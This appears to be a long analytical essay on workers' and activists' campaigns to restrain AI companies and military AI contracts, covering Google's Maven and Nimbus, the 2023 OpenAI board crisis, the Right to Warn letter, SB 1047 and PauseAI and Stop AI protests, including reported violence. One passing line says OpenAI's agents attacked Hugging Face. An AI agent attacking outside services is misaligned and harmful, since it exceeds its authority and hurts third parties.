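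### Why Google gave way once and not again

A petition failed in a more recent dispute at Google, which counts against concluding from Maven and Nimbus that petitions work and sit-ins don't. In spring 2026 the company agreed to let the American military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about a thousand, according to Nolan. The letter was as polite as the one of 2018, and the Pentagon was again the customer. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

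So Google's circumstances had changed as well as the protesters' tactics. The table compares those circumstances across the four earlier cases.

| | Maven | Dragonfly | Nimbus | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What employees did | Petition and resignations | Leak, letters and a resignation | Protests and sit-ins | Vigil, disruption and encampment; information for reporters |
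| What outsiders did | Press reports and academics' letter | Press reports, human rights campaigns and political criticism | Protests by coalition partners | Press investigation, investor pressure and local protests |
| Value | Potentially up to $250 million a year | No public figure | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Hundreds of millions of dollars expected over five years |
| Labour market | Favourable to employees | Favourable to employees | Weakened by layoffs | Weakened by layoffs |
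| Cost of conceding | Low, with little defence business at risk | Low, with no product launched | Higher, with other government customers watching | Limited, because the customer had broken existing terms |
| Outcome | Google's part halted | Halted | Unchanged | Modified |

The size of the Nimbus contract explains little about why Google kept it. Even if Google had received all $1.2 billion in one year, that would have been well under 1% of Alphabet's revenue. Giving up Nimbus would probably have harmed Google's reputation with other governments more than its revenue, because they might not trust their data to a supplier that cancels when its staff object. Microsoft could avoid most of that damage by presenting its decision as the enforcement of a rule, since governments that did not plan to store intercepted phone calls on Azure had little reason to fear the same treatment.

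Employees' bargaining power had fallen too. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. In 2018 Google's staff met Belfield's two conditions, as they were hard to replace and could easily find work elsewhere. By 2024 both were less true of ordinary software engineers, though the most sought-after AI researchers may be an exception.

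Google had also made it harder for employees to find one another. Laura Nolan said that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A DeepMind researcher said in 2026 that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal, let alone the letter. Microsoft employees complained that the company restricted internal use of words such as "Gaza" and "genocide", according to TRT World's *Microsoft workers stage protest at headquarters over Israel military contracts*. In Granovetter's model, people waiting for enough colleagues to join will stay silent if they never learn how many have.

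Finally, Google had more to lose by refusing the Pentagon in 2026 than in 2018, when it had risked one contract. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could say that it was doing what its competitors did. Anthropic refused them, with support from workers at several other companies, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. If Google had also refused, it would have risked its sales to every company that worked for the American military, as well as the contract itself.

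These changes happened together, so the cases can't show which mattered most. But they suggest that an employee campaign modeled on those of 2018 would achieve less now, even if it avoided confrontational tactics.

### One contract and a central product

All of these employees asked for less than a campaign to stop the development of more powerful AI would. Even if Unit 8200's business had been worth $1 billion to Microsoft over five years, which is probably too high, that would have been $200 million a year, or less than 0.1% of the company's annual revenue of about $280 billion. An AI company that stopped developing new models would risk most of its future income, and no plausible number of resignations would cost it as much.

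A contract is also easy to separate from the rest of the business. Microsoft switched off certain subscriptions for one customer while keeping Azure running for the others. Lawfare calls this power a "kill switch" that a company can use against a government's surveillance programme. A company has no such switch for its next AI model, because the same model serves hospitals, programmers and armies.

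This also makes it harder for employees to refuse work on uses they oppose. In 2018 a Google engineer could refuse to work on Maven because it was a distinct project. Under the 2026 deal, the Pentagon uses the general models that DeepMind is building anyway. The researcher who spoke to Nolan worried that "the things I’ve pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. To avoid contributing, the researcher would have to stop improving Gemini altogether, which in practice means leaving the job.

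Fewer employees are likely to support a demand to stop training more powerful AI models than a demand to drop a military contract. Google engineers could sign the Maven letter because they were pacifists, distrusted drone strikes, or thought an internet company should stay out of the arms business. They did not have to believe that Google should stop making its main products, and they could expect their jobs to stay the same. A letter asking an AI company to stop this training appeals only to staff who think their own work has become too dangerous to continue.

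Success also means different things for the two demands. Google's staff wanted their company to stay out of the business of war, and they achieved that for a time, even if the Pentagon hired another company. It mattered little to Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded whether Microsoft or Amazon stored the recordings. Similarly, one company's refusal to build a model does little for people who fear a catastrophe from AI if another company builds it.

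## Quiet influence inside AI companies and its first tests, 2022–2024

The Google engineers who signed the Maven letter mostly wanted their company to keep making its main products. Some researchers who took jobs at AI companies feared that those companies' main product might one day kill everyone.

Many of these insiders had been at the companies from the start. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to keep AI from destroying the world, and Anthropic's founders were OpenAI safety researchers who wanted a more cautious company. They hoped that a careful team with a clear lead could slow down and check its work, which companies in a close race could not do without falling behind. Safety researchers also needed to study the most advanced models, which the companies owned.

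AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* points out that safety researchers and the people making AI more powerful both hoped for a technological utopia and saw AI as the best tool for reaching it. They disagreed about timing and precautions. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI safety field had long preferred to work behind closed doors with executives and policymakers, so influencing companies from the inside suited it.

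### Alexander's case for staying friendly

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander defended this arrangement in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (also listed as Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*). He imagined a world in which Exxon did "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace did "fossil fuel safety", and everyone went to the same parties. Readers often asked him why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. People who feared AI could at least glare at friends who took jobs there and press for heavy regulation. He ruled out violence because he thought it was the surest way to lose all support.

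His main objection was that shaming would most harm the companies most capable of feeling shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down because their leaders were persuaded or "their employees grumbled and quit", companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The dates were invented, and he conceded that a much longer delay might be worthwhile even if a less careful company then won.

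The argument is awkward for a campaign that relies on insider allies, because those allies are probably most common at the companies that Alexander thinks the campaign should least want to slow.

Alexander also listed what safety advocates might lose in a public fight. The companies paid for good safety research, gave the researchers access to their latest models and listened to proposals for common safety policies. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or mildly positive about safety, but they might come to see its advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He was still willing to slow AI through government rules, including ones that the big companies helped write and that shut out their smaller competitors.

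The case depends on whether the companies' goodwill lasts and changes what they do. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sometimes said he might slow down near superintelligence, as Alexander noted, but nobody outside the company could hold him to that.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered Alexander and other sceptics that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She objected to the idea that pressing for slower progress meant "defecting" against friends at the companies. Most AI researchers presumably did not want to destroy the world, she argued, so asking them for caution could be a way of cooperating with them. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. Grace accepted that companies might retaliate, but said people should then say "we might get punished" and not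 talk as if they were betraying someone.

She also asked who "we" were. Even if pressure from the AI safety community would feel like a betrayal, people outside it could apply that pressure. This works only if a company can tell the two groups apart, or has a reason to.

Grace used a simple game to question the fear of losing a race. Two sides each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a disaster in which both sides lose ten units and nobody takes anything. On average, the results for one side are:

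| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Whether a side should build depends on the chance of disaster, *p*, and sometimes on what the other side does. Building alone is worth 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 45%. Below 45%, each side does better by building regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each does better by building if the other will and holding back if it won't. Above 90%, neither should build.

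The 5–10% in the survey is far below 45%, but Grace noted that the loss from extinction would be much more than ten times the price of building AI. If each side lost 100 units in a disaster, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%. The game can't show whether AI companies should race, because the answer depends on numbers nobody knows. But it does give a reason for a conditional pause, a commitment to stop developing more powerful models if the other major developers credibly do the same. Between the two thresholds, each side does better to hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

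Grace was doubtful about influence from within. She reasoned that if a superhuman AI would follow its own aims, the values of the people who switched it on would matter little unless those values stopped them from doing so. She added that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

### Elmore's case for an outside game

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, began organising protests in 2023 for a global pause on the most advanced AI models, lasting until it was safe to continue. She argued that the AI safety field had used the inside game because the public once dismissed its fears as science fiction. The public no longer did so after ChatGPT appeared. In an August 2023 poll, 82% of American adults said AI development should go slowly and deliberately.

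Elmore thought people who favored influencing AI companies from the inside overlooked the drawbacks. When someone helps build a technology they call deadly, the public may conclude that their warnings are insincere. People who depend on the companies for a salary or access to models may grow too gentle with them. Outside pressure could also help those working with the companies. An independent group that tests models has to worry about losing access, but it has much less reason to worry if the company needs its approval to reassure the public.

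Her model was the animal welfare movement. The Good Food Institute welcomed an investment by Tyson, a large meat producer, in a company developing meat grown without slaughter, while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. More radical activists broke into farms at night to film the animals and rescue some. A company facing all three has more reason to settle with a moderate group. Elmore said that animal advocates seldom worried about radicals spoiling their work. One reader disagreed because he had met people who would not listen to him after other vegans had sworn at them.

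The experiments on radical flanks support only a modest version of her argument, because the moderate groups gained little or nothing. The comparison also has the same gap as the Monsanto one, since animal groups had few allies inside Tyson to lose, so it can't settle how protesters should treat AI company employees. Campaigners were still disputing that question in 2026.

Elmore discussed her approach in autumn 2023 with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, in jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had attended one of her protests with a sign reading "Careful Now", wording he chose partly because nothing else he fully believed would fit. He compared careful thinking to work in a semiconductor factory's clean room and feared that political slogans would contaminate it. By the end of the dialogue he suspected that his community's aversion to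 advocacy was irrational, though he still wanted someone else to do the protesting.

Elmore thought the biggest obstacle was people's fear for their job prospects, because the companies would dislike the protests. Miles called this "straightforward cowardice" and said nobody would be fired for it. Neither offered evidence, but within months OpenAI's staff had reason to take the fear more seriously.

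### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

People worried about AI had an unusually strong position at one company, OpenAI. A non-profit board controlled it, and the board's duty was to the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats. Hetzner (2023) reported that some staff were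 now reassessing the company's future.

The directors had accused Altman of dishonesty rather than of building a particular dangerous model, but some of the complaints concerned safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts later testimony by Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board. Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified that he had considered acting against Altman for at least a year and had gathered evidence of Altman's dishonesty at the board's request. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* adds that Sutskever thought Altman's conduct did not serve the goal of safe AI. Both witnesses had since founded rival companies, and they testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another rival. A jury rejected the lawsuit, Tabios (2026)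 reported in May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

Money was one reason employees signed the open letter. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reports that three former employees no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (DailyAI, 2023), citing Business Insider, says that few employees wanted to work for Microsoft and that the threat to go there was partly a bluff.

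Others signed to save the company. The board had not explained its decision in any detail, and the letter accused it of saying that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, who had left with him, were brought back (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati wanted Altman to stay despite her complaints because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Even Sutskever signed, which he described as a "Hail Mary" to stop the company from being destroyed, according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*.

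According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner thought many employees had signed out of fear because they had seen Altman retaliate against people. She had a reputation to defend, but her explanation fits the numbers well. In Granovetter's model, a growing list makes signing safer. Here it also made refusing riskier, because the other 23 employees stood out once 747 had signed.

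No employees at an AI company have shown more bargaining power than OpenAI's did. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could withstand a breakdown in talks, but OpenAI could not. They used that power to defeat the directors who were supposed to be able to restrain the company. A campaign cannot assume that employees will use their leverage in its favour, particularly when those employees own shares. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice", even with every advantage.

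### Departures, exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. After the two left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike's move to Anthropic strengthened a competitor he thought more careful, as Alexander might have hoped.

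Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left in April and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. The agreement lasted for life and barred people even from mentioning that it existed. By refusing, he risked losing shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the Vox investigation in May, OpenAI dropped the threat to people's shares and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

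Staff and outside critics had therefore been judging OpenAI without hearing freely from many former employees. In Hirschman's terms, the company had put a financial penalty on combining exit with voice. A defector who was willing to lose the money and a journalist with documents ended the practice within days. Colleagues may have objected privately before that, but if they did, their objections had not ended the agreements.

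On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signers asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to allow open criticism as long as it did not reveal trade secrets. They also asked the companies to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information after other channels had failed.

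Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AI as capable as people, but he made only one specific complaint to the press. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that confidentiality agreements may explain why the charges had so little detail. That is possible, but an outsider could not tell whether a signer was forbidden to give details or had none to give.

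OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate. The company had dropped its worst exit terms before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause that change. In October Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The signers had changed some company practices, but no project had stopped or slowed.

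### The employees' letter for SB 1047

The next letter supported SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

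On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and said companies could feasibly test for such dangers. Many signatories were contradicting their own employers' lobbyists, which gave the letter credibility an outside group could not have supplied.

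Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it singled out the largest models while smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Technology investors and several prominent Democrats in Congress had also urged him to reject it. He had a large local industry to protect, and the employees had no work to withhold from him because he did not employ them, nor had they threatened to resign.

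Far more people had signed the letter supporting Altman, at a single company and in about a day. They were defending their employer and their shares, while the supporters of SB 1047 were asking the state to restrain their employers. A letter that threatens nobody's job is much easier to sign, so the difference does not show how many staff favoured regulation. The veto delayed and weakened regulation but did not end it. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects some employees who report serious dangers.

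### What the inside game had won

Insiders' clearest successes by the end of 2024 were in government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required some transparency from developers, and with the EU AI Act's provisions on transparency and on testing models by trying to make them misbehave. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited experts from the leading companies to examine their models, and other countries set up similar bodies. ChatGPT had also made politicians pay attention to AI, so insiders probably shaped these measures more than they caused them.

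The British institute has survived, but some of the other gains did not last. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That delay mainly affects uses such as hiring, not the testing of the most advanced models.

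Researchers inside the companies had won money, computing power and a culture in which colleagues criticised weak safeguards, but managers could withdraw these gains, as the Superalignment team discovered. Critics also worried that the companies were "safetywashing", using safety work to look responsible, much as the government had used George Ball. Some of the research may still make future systems safer, which is what many of these employees had joined to do. A count of halted or delayed projects would not include this benefit.

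As a way to slow AI, quiet influence had poor results. No major company had publicly stopped developing more powerful models because its safety staff objected. Alexander had feared that hostility would make the safety community lose its friends inside the companies, but many of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024 without any large campaign of shaming, mainly because of how the company was run. Their departures don't show that hostility would have been harmless, since protests were still small and most of those who left kept working on AI safety, some at rival companies.

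## Protest outside AI companies and the dispute over how to treat employees, 2025–2026

Protests at AI companies grew in 2025 and 2026, and the organisers disagreed about how to treat the companies' employees. Some protesters blocked office doors, and some asked employees to march with them. Others spoke to customers and politicians and hardly mentioned employees.

Several organisers had started in PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI. Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. She told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she had "kicked out" two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law. The two activists founded Stop AI in 2024.

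### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI, which wanted a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, announced a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office for 21 October 2024. Its members planned to return after each arrest until a court kept them in jail. At trial, they would plead necessity, arguing that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Stop AI claimed in the announcement that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. One organiser was less hopeful and expected the blockades to annoy OpenAI and attract attention while other communities did most of the work.

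Protesters who blockade an office ask nothing of its employees except to keep out. Stop AI also put the chance that such AI would cause human extinction at more than 99%, far above the 5–10% given by the median researcher in the survey Grace cited. An engineer who put the chance at 10% could be badly frightened and still think Stop AI was wrong.

In February 2025 police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of an OpenAI office, WIRED reported. Reichstadter went to jail that December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay off the company's premises. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* calls her the first anti-AI protester believed to have gone to jail for direct action, presumably not counting Reichstadter's time in custody.

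In between, Reichstadter had tried a different tactic, a hunger strike. He began it on 1 September 2025, sitting with a folding chair and a chalkboard near the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters. According to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), he called on the company's "management, directors and employees" to stop their "reckless actions" and repair the harm they had done. He also delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to stop developing more advanced AI. He ended the strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes.

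Within days Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Dazed's *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* names a second striker, Denys Sheremet. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter. He wanted Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would release no new frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to pause, according to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind*. An Anthropic engineer who agreed with Reichstadter had to want her company to drop out of the race alone, but a DeepMind engineer could support Trazzi's demand without wanting that.

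Morgan reports that neither company responded. A hunger strike doesn't obstruct employees, but it can still feel like an accusation to them. One reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an online essay, called the tactic borderline violent because a striker's death would burden AI developers with enormous guilt, which they would take as a very personal attack. The reader was guessing how employees feel, and no employee's own account of the strikes seems to have been published.

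### Marches that invited employees

Trazzi went on to found Stop the AI Race, which extended his request to Hassabis to the whole industry, demanding that the chief executive of every major AI company publicly commit to a conditional pause. On 21 March 2026 the group marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, while Transformer estimated the crowd at from a few dozen to a couple of hundred.

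The next march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Thirteen groups took part, and a supporter published an appeal for employees to come even if their own company was a target. Estimates of the turnout again differ. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) gives about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives over 200, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

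The pause that Stop the AI Race proposed would also harm employees less than closing Seabrook would have harmed its electricians. According to Hindustan Times, companies could keep selling their existing models, and researchers working on more powerful models could move to safety work or to AI with narrower uses. Most could keep working in their profession, though they would lose a project and perhaps a good deal of money, since the value of their shares depends partly on investors expecting better models.

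The march was less welcoming in tone, with Trazzi leading the crowd in chanting expletives against Altman and Amodei, according to Financial Express. Nine days later, members of the group protested outside Anthropic, where the group planned to be every day until its demands were met. Employees walked in and out past the group's large black flag, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). Trazzi told the newspaper that the problem was the competition between the companies, "not the companies themselves being evil". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not answer the newspaper's request for comment.

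In September, after Amodei and Altman had called for government help in slowing AI development, Trazzi's group organised another march, this time to San Francisco's City Hall. It asked AI company employees to join in urging the mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Employees who supported this would be petitioning their local government, possibly in agreement with their chief executive. But the city would have little power to stop a company from training its models elsewhere.

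By July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly answered the demand for a conditional pause, according to Financial Express. In January Hassabis had replied "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause. Stop the AI Race found this encouraging but pointed out that it committed him to nothing. The demand had not changed the companies' AI development.

There are also few observations of how employees behaved. In early March 2026 a small crowd outside OpenAI chanted against military uses of AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a handful of people, whom its reporter assumed to be employees, going in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact". They may have disagreed with the protesters, been embarrassed, or just not wanted to talk.

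### Campaigns that looked past employees

Other campaigns tried to influence AI companies without their employees' help. QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using ChatGPT, attracted growing attention in early 2026, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). An OpenAI employee who publicly supported it would be in much the same position as Caroline Hunter at Polaroid, campaigning against her own employer's sales.

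Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain to demand legally binding citizens' assemblies on how companies should develop AI. Its first protest, on 28 February 2026, was a fairly conventional march with PauseAI's British branch past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted chief executives to publicly support a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK* says the two groups came in equal numbers and presents this as a success in bringing together people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about extinction.

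By October Pull the Plug was disrupting the industry's events. Four activists planned to interrupt a London dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the room. One of them, a bartender called Emma, said she wanted to make technology executives "feel uncomfortable and get some answers". The previous month another member had climbed on to a chair at an AI conference to give a speech, and the video drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. These details come from the report in Formosa Deportiva. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian summary of the same events, credits that report to *The Guardian*.

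The organisers also said that an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs the group, which has about 300 members. The funder would count as an insider ally only if he or she worked for one of the companies the group targets, and the report does not say so. Still, a well-paid employee can give money to a campaign without being seen at a protest or handing over secrets. The gift shows that confrontational tactics do not put off everyone in the industry, though one donor is little evidence of what others there think.

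Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who runs PauseAI's international organisation, called such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expected it to let the companies dismiss the whole movement as criminal and turn the public against it. PauseAI could wait for volunteers to come to it. About 100 people a week signed up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning, 681 people signed up, and his warning drew more recruits than any protest had.

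The largest coalition of the year said little to employees specifically. Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and trade unions, called a national walkout for 20 October to "freeze AI" until the public and Congress could set rules for it. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports events in 50 American cities and on college campuses, and a rally of about two dozen people outside OpenAI. A walkout normally involves workers leaving their jobs, but the people planning to walk out in Boston were college students, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

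### The threat at OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. An internal message warned that a man from Stop AI "has expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", WIRED reported. The company circulated three photographs of him and told employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. A senior member of the security team said, however, that there was no sign of an active threat.

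The man was Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders. Stop AI said that earlier in the week he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced non-violence. The group had expelled him, told the police that it feared for AI developers, and contacted the companies' security teams. Kirchner did not immediately respond to WIRED. He was still missing in July 2026, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

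PauseAI US condemned the threat and stressed that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. It said its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and avoid violence, and it turns away protest signs with imagery such as blood. At its protests, a volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the pavement. PauseAI US is among the harshest critics of AI companies' employees, but it takes more care than most groups not to frighten them in person.

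In the early hours of 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. According to Transformer, officers found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police arrested two other people over shots fired at the house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

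PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked in its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring their concerns could make violence more likely. Neither could show what had motivated this suspect.

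The groups' similar names make them easy to confuse, and their members sometimes march together. Stop AI took part in Trazzi's March demonstration, and Elmore spoke there. An OpenAI employee who had hidden her badge on the way home in November could have seen in that crowd both the group whose co-founder had caused the alarm and the group that had expelled him. Simpson and colleagues had suggested that such links could hurt moderate groups.

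*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicted that attacks on AI company staff would make employees close ranks. Managers would start to treat anyone who raised safety concerns as a possible security threat, and companies would shut out sympathisers in the name of protecting their staff. This prediction is plausible and fits Novartis's experience with opponents of animal testing. But in July, three months after the attack on Altman's home, over a thousand AI company employees signed the letter asking for slower development. The violence had evidently not silenced them, although more people might have signed without it. Among the protesters, Goldman reported that Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members worried about being associated with the attack.

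### Elmore's case for stigma

By 2026 Elmore had given up on persuading people inside the companies, and she wanted their friends to give up on them too. In a farewell message to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has supplied many AI safety researchers, she wrote that she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company. They could still contact her if they wanted to "spill dirt" or needed help leaving. Of the four things a campaign can ask of an employee, she was still interested in leaking and quitting.

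Joe Carlsmith became Elmore's best-known example. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving a large grant-making organisation for Anthropic, and wrote at length about his doubts, including his belief that companies like Anthropic might well destroy humanity's future. Elmore replied, "Sellout." She later told Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody who was serious about safety could work at Anthropic.

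Elmore believes elected governments should control AI, so she sees little value in negotiating with AI companies' staff. She said polls showed 60 to 80% support for her organisation's demands, and she had moved to Washington to concentrate on politicians. She also thinks that salaries and shares distort employees' judgement, and that safety researchers who need a company's permission to study its models can't hold it to account. In her view, critics should stop giving the companies the benefit of the doubt, because the companies depend on it.

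Stigma might work by making it harder for AI companies to hire. They have recruited many people from the community Elmore was addressing, so its disapproval could matter more to a candidate than a stranger's. The German drug companies are the best historical support for this, although embarrassment there did not turn scientists against biotechnology itself. Elmore has not identified anyone who turned down or left a job at an AI company because of her criticism, and Carlsmith went to Anthropic.

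Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US and agrees with much of what Elmore says, objected to her guessing at people's motives. She had claimed that a policy expert who joined OpenAI would have preferred Anthropic, and Shapira pointed out that she could not know this. Elmore answered that she was willing to speculate more than debaters normally allow, because the person concerned would know whether she was right. Such a guess might make someone reconsider in private, but it is more likely to fail if it is wrong, because the person then has a good reason to ignore the rest of her criticism.

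A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of Elmore's earlier writing, told her it was a mistake to write off people like him. Another cited a survey in which only 5% of users of the community's main forum wanted to speed up AI, while 26% wanted some form of pause immediately. A third replied that Elmore was mainly accusing people who thought the companies might kill everyone but stayed friendly with their staff, rather than people who wanted faster AI, and that the survey did not ask about this.

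### Making enemies and keeping moderates

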